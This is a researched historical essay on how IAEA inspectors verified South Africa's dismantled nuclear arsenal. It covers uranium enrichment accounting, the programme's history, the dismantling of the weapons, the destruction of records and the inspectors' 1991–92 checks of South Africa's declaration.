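# How inspectors verified South Africa's dismantled nuclear arsenal

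## Enriched uranium, nuclear safeguards and South Africa's weapons programme

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons of its own and then given them all up. Between 1979 and 1989 its government made six nuclear explosive devices and part of a seventh. It dismantled them, joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 10 July 1991, and kept the programme secret until President F. W. de Klerk announced it to parliament on 24 March 1993.

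By the day of that speech, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that verifies states' nuclear declarations, had been working in the country for sixteen months. They had a list of all the nuclear material South Africa held, including hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. South Africa was in effect claiming that this was everything it had ever made, apart from what it had already used up. The inspectors had to test that claim years after the uranium had left the plant, which none of them had seen operating.

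Inspectors could check South Africa's declared inventory by working out how much weapon-grade uranium the country had been able to produce and comparing the two figures. A search could not show that the inventory was complete. One South African device contained about 55 kg of uranium, which takes up roughly three litres as metal, so a missing bomb's worth could be in a small locked room anywhere in the country.

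### Uranium-235 and the gun-type weapon

Nearly all natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238. About 0.71% is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Bombs and most nuclear power stations need a higher concentration of U-235. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium, the feed, into a small stream richer in U-235 and a much larger depleted stream, the tails. The fraction of U-235 in a batch is its assay. Uranium with an assay above the natural level but below 20% is low enriched uranium (LEU), and power reactors usually run on 3 to 5%. From 20% upwards it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). South Africa's weapons used HEU of roughly 80 to 90%, all of it from the Pilot Enrichment Plant, or Y plant, near Pelindaba, outside Pretoria.

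Enrichment moves U-235 from one stream to another without creating or destroying any, so the quantities have to add up. Write F, P and T for the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t for their assays:

F = P + T

F × f = P × p + T × t

which together give F = P × (p − t) / (f − t).

A plant needs about 12 tonnes of natural uranium to produce a 55 kg core enriched to 90%, if the tails assay is, for example, 0.3%. That feed contains about 85 kg of U-235, of which just under 50 kg ends up in the core and about 36 kg stays in the tails. An inspector who knows the feed and can measure the tails can therefore calculate the plant's enriched output without having seen it.

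South Africa chose the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, the gun type. Robert Kelley (2020) explains in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that this weapon holds its HEU in two pieces, each too small to explode, and fires one into the other. Kelley is an American weapons engineer and in 1993 was the only IAEA employee with the clearance to examine South Africa's designs. The Hiroshima bomb worked in the same way, and its makers had never tested it. A design that needed no test explosion suited a government that wanted to deny having weapons. Elin Enger (2008) points out in *South Africa's nuclear weapons programme* that the engineers also needed something simple that they could trust to work on the first attempt.

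South Africa's simple gun-type design needed more highly enriched uranium (HEU) than an implosion design. An implosion weapon uses explosives to squeeze its core to a higher density, so it needs much less HEU than a gun-type weapon, which leaves the metal at its ordinary density. In 1994, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, put the HEU in each South African device at about 55 kg. Seven such cores would contain about 385 kg. Albright also reported a preliminary estimate that the same material would have made fourteen implosion weapons.

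Those figures show roughly how accurate the later accounting had to be. To rule out one more gun-type weapon, the inspectors had to account for South Africa's HEU to within about 55 kg, a seventh of what the known cores contained. To rule out a single implosion weapon, they had to account for it to within half that margin.

### What a new treaty member has to declare

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had already tested a weapon, and every other member promises to have none. South Africa refused to sign and called the principle unfair. It still dealt with the IAEA, but under an older type of agreement that covered particular facilities, such as Safari-1, a US-supplied research reactor. That agreement did not oblige South Africa to declare the Y plant, and no inspector entered the plant during the twelve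 years it made HEU.

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of its nuclear material under IAEA verification, and then files an initial report listing that material. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. The government filed its initial report on 30 October, listing the stocks it had held a month earlier.

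Inspectors check whether such a report is correct and complete. It is correct if the material matches the entries. For example, a declared drum must be present and have the stated weight, and a sample from it must have the declared assay. The report is complete if it includes everything it should, so one with only correct entries would still be incomplete if it omitted a bomb core.

Completeness is much harder to check because inspectors can't weigh material that hasn't been declared. They have to estimate how much should exist from what went into the plant, how it ran and what it discarded. Undeclared material could go undetected within the uncertainty of that estimate. In September 1991, the IAEA's General Conference specifically instructed the Director General to verify the completeness of South Africa's inventory.

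None of this obliged South Africa to disclose its former weapons programme. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that ran the enrichment plants, argued that the NPT applies only from the date a state joins. He added that the instruction to check completeness covered material and facilities but not programmes that had already ended. His position was partly self-serving, since he had also chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, but independent writers agree with him on the law. Kelley notes that South Africa had done its weapons work before it joined and so had not violated the treaty. Albright of ISIS adds that South Africa did not even have to declare the building at Pelindaba where scientists had tested the first HEU core, because the declaration covered only facilities that existed at the time of joining.

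South Africa's initial report had to include all nuclear material it still held, whatever its history, so highly enriched uranium that the Y plant made in 1985 had to be declared if it still existed in 1991. Stumpf conceded that this rule forces inspectors to investigate the past of any new member with a large nuclear industry, to make sure that no undeclared material remains. In South Africa, they had to go back twenty years or more. The government could lawfully declare the uranium from its bombs without disclosing the bombs themselves, and it did so for almost seventeen months. Stumpf told Albright of ISIS that ministers had feared confrontational inspections like those then going on in Iraq.

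### From mining explosives to an arsenal

The programme began with an interest in using nuclear explosives for mining, at a time in the 1960s when the United States was developing them for civil engineering. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board, the AEC's predecessor, set up a committee on the subject, and in March 1971 the minister of mines allowed it to start secret research on nuclear explosives. J. W. de Villiers, the scientist widely believed to have led the effort, told ISIS that three engineers initially did all the work on ballistics and implosion theory. In May 1974 a small team fired a scale model of a gun-type device with a projectile of non-nuclear material. Later that year Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a nuclear explosive and the construction of a test site.

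Sources disagree on whether Vorster was approving a weapon. De Klerk told parliament that the decision to build a deterrent dated from 1974, and the IAEA inspectors also dated the change of aim to that year. Stumpf maintained that the work stayed peaceful until about 1977 and that the government adopted a deterrent strategy only in April 1978. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, list two other dates: Armscor, the state arms company, favoured October 1978, and a 1983 American intelligence report gave 1973. Stumpf's version is a little hard to accept, since it implies that a top-secret underground test site was intended for a mining aid, and Kelley thinks senior officials probably had military ambitions from early on. The dispute matters less for the uranium account, because the Y plant delivered its first HEU in January 1978 and the amount it went on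 to make does not depend on Vorster's intentions in 1974.

The test site nearly ended the weapons programme's secrecy. By 1977 the Atomic Energy Board had sunk two shafts at Vastrap, a testing range in the Kalahari desert, one almost 400 metres deep and the other a little over 200. South African officials say they planned a "cold" test for August 1977, a full rehearsal with depleted uranium in place of the HEU. On 30 July a Soviet satellite spotted the site. Another made four more passes by 6 August, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. Western governments pressed South Africa to stop over the next two weeks. The French foreign minister warned of "grave consequences". France held the contract to build Koeberg, South Africa's first nuclear power station. De Villiers told ISIS that he shut the site down as soon as it was exposed.

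Kelley heard a more colourful version from a South African colleague, who said work at the site ended in September. A small aeroplane, possibly the American ambassador's, flew over the site and disappeared. The next evening the crew received orders to leave and buried equipment in their hurry to get out before any foreigners arrived.

Soviet and Western governments believed at the time that they had stopped a real nuclear explosion. They were almost certainly wrong about that test, because the Y plant had not yet delivered any HEU, but Barletta and Ellington record that the Board meant to follow the cold test with a live one in 1978.

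The affair led to Armscor taking over the design and production of the weapons in 1979. Kelley attributes the change to the government's embarrassment over scientists who had no sense of military security. In May 1981 Armscor opened a purpose-built works called Circle, hidden in the middle of a vehicle-testing ground a few kilometres from Pelindaba. The Atomic Energy Board, and later the AEC, continued to supply the HEU. From then on the uranium passed back and forth between two organisations, and both kept records of it, which later helped the inspectors.

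The exposure also prompted officials to write down what the weapons were for. In the first phase of the 1978 strategy, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened South African territory, the government would privately tell the United States or another Western power about the weapons, hoping that country would intervene. If this failed, the government would announce the weapons publicly or detonate one underground. Stumpf states that the government never went beyond the first phase.

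The Atomic Energy Board had built a second, smaller device without a core in 1978. In November 1979 it loaded the device with the first 55 kg of HEU, enriched to about 80%, which gave South Africa a nuclear explosive. The device was meant only for an underground demonstration, and no aircraft could have delivered it.

Two months earlier, on 22 September 1979, an American satellite had recorded a double flash near the southern tip of Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion, and South Africa was the first suspect. A secret test would matter a great deal to the uranium account because it would have used up an undeclared core. Stumpf and Kelley both argue that the country did not yet have enough HEU to spare. Their argument is persuasive if one trusts the Y plant's production records, which the inspectors later had to check. According to Kelley, the international conclusion as of 2020 was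 that Israel had carried out some sort of nuclear test, while the official American position is still that the satellite recorded a random event.

In July 1979 a government committee recommended a total of seven weapons, and in September 1985 President P. W. Botha confirmed seven as the limit. He also stopped work on plutonium devices but let research on implosion continue. Kelley finds it odd that Armscor obtained money that year for new laboratories to develop implosion weapons. The laboratories were just nearing completion when the programme ended.

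Accounts give two dates for the end of the weapons programme because it ended in two steps. In September 1989, the month he became president, de Klerk told his senior advisers that apartheid and the weapons programme both had to end, and he asked for a plan. A committee of officials from the AEC, Armscor and the armed forces delivered one in November and de Klerk approved it, so the IAEA dates the decision to that month. The Y plant shut down on 1 February 1990, and the written order to dismantle the weapons followed on 26 February.

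### When Armscor finished the weapons

Stumpf described production after 1982 as orderly, at slightly less than one device a year, in line with the enrichment plant's output. Kelley says this is correct on average but misleading as an account of what happened. In 1993 he went through the build records, which South Africa had kept in one box per device. Armscor made every weapon in two halves, a front and a rear, and stored them in separate vaults. The halves had separate completion dates, and a weapon needed both.

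| Device | Date given by the IAEA | Kelley's date for the front half | Kelley's date for the rear half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration device | November 1979 | November 1979 | November 1979 |
| Prototype | December 1982 | December 1982 | December 1982 |
| 306 | 1987 to 1989 | June 1986 | June 1988 |
| 501 | August 1987 | August 1987 | June 1988 |
| 502 | 1987 to 1989 | January 1988 | July 1988 |
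| 503 | 1987 to 1989 | November 1988 | March 1989 |
| 504 | 1987 to 1989 | March 1989 | March 1989 |
| Seventh device | never completed | core machined only | never completed |

The IAEA did not number the devices, so the match between its "first qualified production model" of August 1987 and device 501 rests on the date of 501's front half. If the match is right, the official date is about ten months too early for a usable weapon.

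The table lists seven finished devices, although everyone agrees that South Africa ended up with six. Kelley explains that Armscor took the 1982 prototype apart and reused its pieces in a later weapon, though his table and chart differ on which one. The reuse also explains why the IAEA report gives five production weapons in its main text but four in the attached chronology.

The IAEA inspectors attributed Armscor's long delay to a rigorous programme of engineering tests for safety and security. According to Kelley, Armscor dropped a dummy bomb and discovered that a real one might have exploded on hitting the ground, even if nobody had armed it. The engineers then spent years redesigning the rear half. Kelley may well be describing the same problem as the inspectors, but more bluntly.

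Kelley's dates deserve some caution because few people can check them. The IAEA lost or destroyed most of its working papers from the 1993 visits, and he relies on his own notes and a history Gould published in 2009. But he saw the records himself, and Albright, drawing on interviews with Armscor staff for ISIS in 1994, also wrote that most of the weapons dated from after 1987.

The dispute matters for verification because, on Kelley's dates, the Y plant kept making HEU through most of the 1980s while Armscor finished no weapons. Enough HEU for several devices must have accumulated in storage, so an inspector can learn very little about how much the country had made by a given year from the number of weapons it had then. If weapons had been completed in step with the plant's output, as Stumpf claimed, an inspector could have used one record to check the other.

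### Why South Africa built the weapons and why it stopped

The officials who ran the programme attribute it to fear and isolation. A coup in Portugal in 1974 led to the end of Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique, and from 1975 Cuban troops with Soviet backing built up in Angola. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, use archives and interviews to show that the apartheid government saw a communist onslaught coming and expected no outside help against it. Stumpf gives much weight to the American refusal in 1976 to deliver fuel for Safari-1, some of which South Africa had already paid for. These events are consistent with a turn to weapons in the middle or late 1970s, but they cannot explain why the research started in 1971. Kelley doubts the military rationale altogether, because the armed forces showed little interest, nobody specified how powerful the bombs should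 be, and a handful of them would have been of little use against scattered troops in open country. A South African colleague told him, "They did it because they could". According to Albright of ISIS, many members of the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that opposed apartheid, believed that the government would have dropped the bombs on black Africans. He names Roger Jardine, who coordinated the ANC's science and technology policy, as one of them. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, used dozens of interviews with policymakers to compare explanations from security, bureaucratic politics and economic pressure. He found partial support for each, but thought the security explanation weak because the threat was remote. The dates best fit a technical project that began more or less for its own sake and acquired a military purpose as the region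 changed around it.

The official reason for stopping is that the threat had gone. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on the withdrawal of Cuban troops, and NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* adds Namibia's independence, the break-up of the Soviet Union and the price of economic isolation. Some of these events came too late to explain the decision, since de Klerk gave his instruction in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell and two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Other signs of retreat predate his presidency, namely the 1985 limit and a request for talks on joining the NPT, which van Wyk and Möser date to July 1988. The rival explanation is that the white government did not want the ANC to inherit the bomb. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* raises this possibility, notes that de Klerk denied it, and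 doubts that his security services felt the same way. MacKinnon (2025), in *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, reports that the historian Robin Möser searched archives and conducted interviews for a book published in 2024 and found no evidence of such a fear, but objects that the book makes little use of ANC sources. Officials also destroyed the last papers on the programme's policy in March 1993, so the lack of evidence in the archives is less conclusive than it would otherwise be.

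## How the weapons were dismantled and the records destroyed

South Africa took about four years to get rid of its arsenal, and it dealt with the uranium, hardware and papers at different times. Armscor had returned all its HEU to the AEC by September 1991, but it was still breaking up minor components in 1994. Officials shredded most of the weapons papers in 1992 and 1993, while IAEA inspectors were already working in the country. Some accounts instead describe a single clean-up that ended around the time South Africa joined the NPT.

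### The orders of 1990

Preparations began before the written order. In the South Africa Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990), dated 31 January, General Geldenhuys set out the procedures for removing weapons from their vaults. Armscor told ISIS that both halves of a device could be out of their vaults at the same time only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code.

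De Klerk ordered the dismantling on 26 February 1990 by signing a top secret memorandum, the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990). He gave the work to a steering committee of officials from the AEC, Armscor and the Defence Force, chaired by Stumpf. According to Stumpf's list of its tasks, reproduced on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the committee had to take apart the six devices, melt down their HEU and that of the unfinished seventh, and return the metal to the AEC. It also had to decontaminate Armscor's buildings and find other uses for them, close the Y plant, advise the government on when to join the NPT, and destroy the hardware and the "technical design and manufacturing information".

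So from the outset, the government wanted the technical papers destroyed. The list does not include policy papers or the accounts of nuclear material.

De Klerk received the committee's detailed procedures in July 1990 and had to choose between two ways of dismantling the weapons. Armscor could destroy one half of every device first, which would quickly have left South Africa without a usable weapon. Or it could take apart one complete device at a time, which was slower but kept a deterrent until the last one. De Klerk chose the slower way. Barletta and Ellington, citing the historian Mitchell Reiss, add that the project's auditor liked the choice because he thought it would help the staff get used to the idea of giving up the weapons.

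### Melting down the cores

Staff at Circle started dismantling the first device that same month. They took out the HEU, melted it and cast it into ingots, which they kept in a vault on shelves designed to prevent a chain reaction. The first shipment to Pelindaba left on 14 March 1991, eight months after the work began, and the last travelled during the night of 5 to 6 September.

The shipments went at night to keep them secret. Albright of ISIS heard that Armscor at first had military guards patrol the road, but nearby residents noticed them and one demanded to know what was happening. Armscor then withdrew the guards, and later shipments drew less curiosity.

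Melting the cores kept their design secret, but it also destroyed some evidence. An inspector can weigh an ingot and measure its enrichment, which is enough to account for the uranium, but can't determine which core the metal came from or whether it was ever in one.

De Klerk later told parliament that South Africa had fully dismantled the arsenal before it joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Nuclear Weapon Archive calls this incorrect, but that depends on what "dismantled" means. Stumpf considered the job "essentially complete" by late June, so Armscor had probably opened all the devices by the time South Africa joined, but it still held some of their HEU for another eight weeks. The delay made little difference to the inspectors, because the safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, ten days after the last shipment.

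Armscor used that interval to finish cleaning Circle. Workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor of the main uranium workshop until radioactivity fell to the natural background level. The melting and casting equipment went to the AEC. An Armscor official told Albright that they wanted the room clean enough that they could plausibly deny there had ever been a programme. Several of the official's colleagues did not expect the government ever to reveal the programme.

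### What Wynand Mouton audited

De Klerk appointed an independent auditor, Wynand Mouton, a retired nuclear physicist and university professor who reported directly to him. PPNN's *South Africa's nuclear deterrent programme and non-proliferation policy* (1993) records how South African officials described Mouton's instructions at a workshop in Zimbabwe in April 1993. He was to oversee the dismantling of the six devices and make sure that their material, and that of the seventh, passed from Armscor to the AEC. His instructions also covered destroying all the hardware and converting the Armscor building to peaceful use.

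Mouton seems to have done much less than that. According to Kelley, he largely confined himself to removing the HEU and returning it to Pelindaba, which he did well. He had no role in designing the procedures and did not oversee the destruction of the non-nuclear parts or the technical papers.

Concentrating on HEU made sense because a competent workshop can make another gun barrel in weeks, whereas making more HEU requires an enrichment plant and years of operation. But the audit started with the HEU that Armscor held, so Mouton could establish that all of it went back to the AEC but not whether the AEC had made other HEU and never sent it to Armscor. The completeness of South Africa's declaration depended on whether it had.

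The Mail & Guardian quotes de Klerk as saying that "every milligramme" of the material in the devices was accounted for and that an audit later certified this. According to ISIS, however, Armscor weighed its HEU each working day to the nearest 0.1 gram, or 100 milligrams. Even a perfect account would cover only the material that went into the devices.

### Bombs without uranium

Kelley disputes the South African officials' account of when dismantling ended. The officials told the workshop in Zimbabwe that it was over by early July 1991. Kelley writes that Armscor removed the HEU in 1991 but kept the rest of each weapon whole at Circle in case the government wanted to restart the programme. He writes that the government did not decide to break up the remaining parts until 1993.

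Albright's 1994 account, published by ISIS, falls between the other two. He wrote that the major non-nuclear components were still there after the last HEU had left, and that Armscor began destroying many of them in 1992. The IAEA gave no starting date. It reported only that the sensitive components had been destroyed or damaged beyond re-use by 23 March 1993, which fits all three accounts.

It seems safe to conclude that most of the hardware outlasted the uranium by many months, and that the official account's term "dismantled" is much more accurate for the HEU than for the guns. It is harder to establish that the hardware was kept as a hedge. Kelley first saw the programme in 1993 and cites no document or witness for that motive. De Klerk's choice in 1990 to keep a working weapon until the end does suggest that his government liked to keep its options open. But weapons without uranium were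 of little use as a hedge. To rearm them, Armscor would have needed the ingots back, and from late 1991 these were under IAEA safeguards. PPNN's record describes vaults under IAEA seal, with inspections at least once a month. Armscor would then have had to recast and machine the cores, after sending its casting equipment away. Someone may well have thought of the stored weapons as a hedge, but they may also have stayed there because nobody was in a hurry to cut them up.

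Kelley's firsthand observations suggest that the dismantling was unhurried. Workers had cut up the gun barrels so that nobody could fire them, but kept the pieces, which he thought could still serve as models for a new programme. They had simply stored the tungsten–copper parts that surrounded the uranium. Months after the programme officially ended, gauges remained in the measurement laboratory and odd pieces still lay about the workshops.

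### When officials destroyed the papers

South African History Online reports that about 12,000 documents were destroyed and describes their destruction alongside the dismantling of the weapons in 1990 and 1991. The number is hard to check, and most of the documents were almost certainly destroyed later.

The procedures of July 1990 provided for the destruction of design information, but the work was slow. The officials in Zimbabwe admitted that retrieving all the technical drawings took "much longer" than dealing with the devices. Albright dates the start of the destruction to 1992. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documentation, and the IAEA chronology gives 23 March, the day before his speech, as the date of completion. Barletta and Ellington, again following Reiss, say the last policy papers were destroyed on the day of the speech.

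The IAEA report is not quite consistent about when the records were destroyed. Its chronology lists the destruction as complete on 23 March, but according to its main text only "most" of the classified documents had been destroyed by then, and the destruction of technical documents was "nearly completed" when the inspectors visited a month later. Armscor probably shredded drawings from 1992 onwards as it collected them, and the order of March 1993 probably covered whatever remained, including the policy papers, which the 1990 instructions had left out.

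The IAEA was still investigating whether South Africa's declaration was complete, and two members of its team were at Pelindaba on the day of the speech. The government was presumably free to shred the weapons programme's papers, since nothing obliged it to disclose the programme, but it shredded them during the IAEA's inquiry, to which some of them were relevant.

The destruction of the nuclear records was also part of a much wider purge. The *TRC Final Report* of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, dates the start of systematic destruction to 1991 at the National Intelligence Service, 1992 at the police Security Branch and 1993 at the Defence Force. The commission did not examine the nuclear programme, but the archivist Verne Harris, in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, has no doubt that nuclear papers were among those destroyed. He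 adds that researchers have since found traces of the programme in unlikely places. He wants the government to publish an account of what it destroyed and an audit of what is left.

### Which records survived

The losses were very uneven.

| Record | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Operating records and logbooks of the Y plant | The AEC kept them |
| Accounts of HEU moving between the AEC and Armscor | Both organisations kept them |
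| "Build-history" logbooks for the finished weapons and experimental devices | Armscor kept them |
| Lists of parts taken from the deliverable weapons | Armscor kept them, as brief handwritten notes |
| Design drawings and photographs of components | Officials destroyed most of them, from 1992 |
| Papers on policy | Officials destroyed the last of them in March 1993 |
| Software for testing the weapons | Officials said they had destroyed it |
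| Dismantling of the non-nuclear parts of the demonstration device and experimental models | Nobody recorded it |
| Natural and depleted uranium supplied to the weapons programme | Nobody recorded it |

The plant's operating records and the HEU accounts, which bear most directly on how much HEU South Africa made, both survived. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, called the original reports and logbooks crucial at a panel discussion described in VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2015). The shredding did far more damage to the history of who made the decisions and who helped. Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests that it destroyed much of the information about South Africa's collaboration with Israel.

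South Africa decided which evidence the inspectors would see. The surviving records could be genuine and still give a misleading picture if South Africa had removed others that contradicted them. The inspectors therefore had to check the records against one another and against physical measurements.

Armscor kept the logbooks deliberately. Kelley explains that Circle kept a complete set of manufacturing documents for each device so that outsiders such as the IAEA would have tangible evidence that the weapons had existed. This is hard to reconcile with the scrubbing of the same building in 1991 so that officials could deny everything. Perhaps the people involved had different aims, or perhaps the government had not yet decided whether it would ever confess.

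Some technical papers probably survived through neglect. The engineers who carried out the destruction worked at Circle and thought mainly about mechanical parts. Kelley writes that they paid little attention to computer codes or to the records at the AEC, where the physicists had worked. He also reports that papers on implosion, and on boosting the yield with tritium, a form of hydrogen, did not count as sensitive because neither line of work had led to a weapon. That judgement is strange, because a future bomb-maker short of HEU would have found implosion work more useful than another gun-type design.

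The missing accounts of natural and depleted uranium are a minor concern. Armscor and the AEC told the inspectors that they had treated both as ordinary metal of little value. The programme used them in place of HEU in experimental devices. A 55 kg dummy core of natural uranium contains about 0.4 kg of U-235, so it would take well over a hundred missing dummy cores to equal the U-235 in one real core, and even more if they were made of depleted uranium. The IAEA saw no sign that substantial amounts of either were unaccounted for.

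In 1993 the inspectors themselves advised South Africa to destroy every remaining component, photograph and drawing that could reveal the dimensions of the core. Nobody should be able to measure a destroyed part's critical dimensions, recognise its function, or rebuild it faster or more cheaply than by starting again. They asked South Africa to keep the archive records for three months in case they had further questions, and then destroy those too. This was a reasonable precaution against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it meant that nobody could later repeat the inspectors' check on the weapons from the same papers.

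### Why the government kept quiet until 1993

When de Klerk approved the plan to end the programme in November 1989, the government also decided not to announce the programme's existence before joining the NPT. It considered an announcement again when it joined in 1991 but, according to Stumpf, rejected the idea after careful thought.

At the workshop in Zimbabwe, officials offered four reasons for waiting until 1993 to disclose the weapons program. South Africa was in the middle of a profound political transition. The IAEA was preoccupied with Iraq, and South Africa did not want similar treatment. The NPT did not require an announcement. Finally, talks on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa could not continue while South Africa's status was uncertain. This last reason supports disclosure in 1993 but does not explain the delay, since it applied equally in 1991.

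The fear of Iraq-style inspections was probably genuine. From May 1991, IAEA teams in Iraq demolished many buildings and supervised the destruction of equipment worth millions of dollars. South African officials were watching, and Kelley, who worked with them in 1993, confirms that they did not want the same treatment. They had just converted Circle to commercial work and stood to lose it. But the inspections in Iraq began eighteen months after the government first decided, in 1989, to say nothing, so this fear can explain only why it stayed silent at accession.

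Critics suspected that the government was hiding things from its likely successor. Babbage and others think it disarmed to keep the bomb from a black-majority government. The same fear would also explain why it rushed to destroy the papers in 1993, with a democratic election approaching. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the wider purge of records was clearly meant to keep some of them from the incoming government.

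The nuclear papers were a special case because the government had a respectable reason for destroying some of them. A detailed drawing of a core would help anyone who wanted a bomb. But the government also destroyed records of ministers discussing strategy, which would not. Harris makes a similar distinction when he argues that South Africa could answer most questions about its programme without helping anyone build a weapon. Non-proliferation therefore explains the loss of the drawings well enough, but the critics' explanation is better for the policy papers.

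By early 1993 the secret was already getting out. IAEA inspectors had suspected a weapons programme soon after they arrived because Pelindaba held a large stock of weapon-grade metal. They said nothing in public, but the press got hold of the story, and in late 1992 the ANC began alleging that the government might have hidden some of the material from the IAEA. De Klerk acknowledged the pressure in his speech, complaining that the allegations were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". Kelley adds that ministers expected to lose power within a year or two and wanted to leave a clear record of past nuclear work. That motive is hard to reconcile with the government's shredding of records in the week before the speech.

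De Klerk spoke to a special session of parliament on 24 March. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) reports that most members and journalists expected news about the constitutional negotiations. He described the six devices and the strategy behind them, and he invited the IAEA to inspect the former weapons facilities and their records. He also said that all the hardware and design information had been destroyed. This was premature, because the inspectors who came in April saw damaged weapon parts and surviving drawings.

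He also gave assurances that South Africa had not acquired weapons technology or materials from another country or cooperated with one. The Mail & Guardian reports that the magazine *Africa Confidential* confronted his office with court records suggesting otherwise. The office replied that South Africa had bought tritium from various sources, and that tritium has many commercial uses. Albright's sources told him that Israel was one of the suppliers.

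## The first declaration and the inspectors' findings of 1992

While officials in Pretoria were shredding the weapons papers, IAEA inspectors at Pelindaba were checking the uranium from a bomb programme that the South Africans would not disclose to them. The IAEA reported on the first ten months of this work in September 1992. Later checks supported its findings on the uranium, but the report did not mention weapons, and some of the explanations South Africans had given the inspectors were misleading at best.

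### What the General Conference asked for

In September 1991 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of the IAEA's member states, noted in Resolution 567 that South Africa had joined the NPT and signed a safeguards agreement. It asked the Director General to check that the country's list of nuclear installations and material was complete. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the UN General Assembly made a similar request in November.

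Member states had good reason to check a new member's list. Iraq had secretly worked on a bomb while belonging to the NPT. Frank Pabian, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had followed the South African programme for the US Department of Energy for more than twenty years. In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), he records that members of the ANC and others cited Iraq and North Korea when they argued that South Africa's accession to the treaty was not enough.

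The resolution was narrower than it may look since, as Stumpf pointed out, it did not extend to programmes that had already ended.

South Africa's initial report of 30 October 1991 listed fifteen facilities, all owned by the AEC except the Koeberg power station. The report listed no Armscor facilities and did not need to, because Circle had sent away the last of its HEU more than three weeks before the inventory date. The AEC also wrote a separate report on completeness, summarising past production, transfers and imports of uranium.

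The Director General appointed a team of senior safeguards staff in November. Between December 1991 and August 1992 its members met AEC officials three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna. Other inspectors did the routine counting and measuring of what South Africa had declared, and audited the records the team selected. In August 1992 they took inventory at the plants at nearly the same time, which makes it hard to move a drum from one store to another and have it counted twice.

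### What the AEC offered and what the team obtained

The AEC first offered the operating records of the Y plant, which had been shut for almost two years. The team welcomed the offer but told the AEC it was not enough.

The IAEA did not explain why, but the reasons are easy to infer. Operating records describe how a plant ran, not where its uranium went afterward, so a batch of HEU could have disappeared between the Y plant and the vault without leaving a gap in them. These records also did not cover the Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant, or Z plant, which made only LEU for Koeberg.

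They would also have left out most of what the inspectors needed to know about imports. In 1981 South Africa bought LEU abroad, outside safeguards. Albright of ISIS names China as the seller. The AEC said it had used this uranium for Koeberg fuel, but LEU can also be fed into a plant that produces HEU. Assuming tails of 0.3%, a 55 kg core of 90% enriched uranium takes about 12 tonnes of natural uranium but only about 1.8 tonnes of LEU enriched to 3%. An inspector who assumed natural feed throughout could badly underestimate the plant's output. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that anyone had fed imported LEU into either enrichment plant.

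The AEC gave the team the accounts as well as the operating records of the Y plant, including its electricity consumption from 1980 onwards, and the same kinds of records for the Z plant. It also provided the history of all nuclear material flows, including imports, and the yearly figures for missing material that it had calculated for its financial audits. It withheld only the shipping documents for its unsafeguarded imports, to protect the suppliers.

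The team was lucky to have these records, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to keep them for only five years, and many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. There were too many to read in full, so the inspectors made random checks for consistency and looked closely at the periods when production had gone up or down.

The inspectors could no longer examine the machinery that had made the HEU. At the Y plant, they confirmed that the AEC had dismantled and removed the separation units from the most highly enriched stages and was preparing the empty building for a laser enrichment project.

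### Building 5000 at Pelindaba

The inspectors got into every place they asked to see, but it was hard to know which places to ask about. Western intelligence agencies had told the IAEA about Building 5000, which South Africa had not listed. It was a tall grey building in a valley on the edge of the Pelindaba site.

The AEC told the team that its Reactor Development Group had used the building as a "general purpose critical facility". Engineers use such a facility to assemble just enough nuclear fuel to sustain a chain reaction, usually to test reactor calculations. The AEC added that the group had disbanded several years earlier and that the facility had been unused since the early 1980s. This account fitted what the inspectors saw, an empty building with some old equipment and a little radioactive waste. They took environmental samples in and around it.

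A year later the IAEA listed a critical facility among the things the AEC had designed and built for its work on nuclear explosives. According to Kelley, engineers there stacked plates of 80% enriched uranium into a rough 35 kg sphere around 1979 and surrounded it with ten centimetres of stainless steel to reflect neutrons back into the metal. They controlled the experiment from Building 5200, at a safe distance. If their computer codes correctly predicted when this simple shape would go critical, they could trust the same codes for the bomb.

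An AEC official later told Albright of ISIS that nobody loaded the facility with HEU again after the first test, even for civilian experiments, so the "general purpose" facility apparently had only one use.

Accounts of that test differ. Albright wrote that the gun-type device itself was tested in the building, and Barletta and Ellington agree. Kelley describes two separate experiments. In his account, the test on the actual device took place on a tabletop in Building 5200, where an operator used a metre rule to push the uranium projectile towards the other half. The engineers plotted readings from a neutron counter to work out where the chain reaction would start, and stopped short of that point. Other writers may have treated this experiment and the one next door as a single test.

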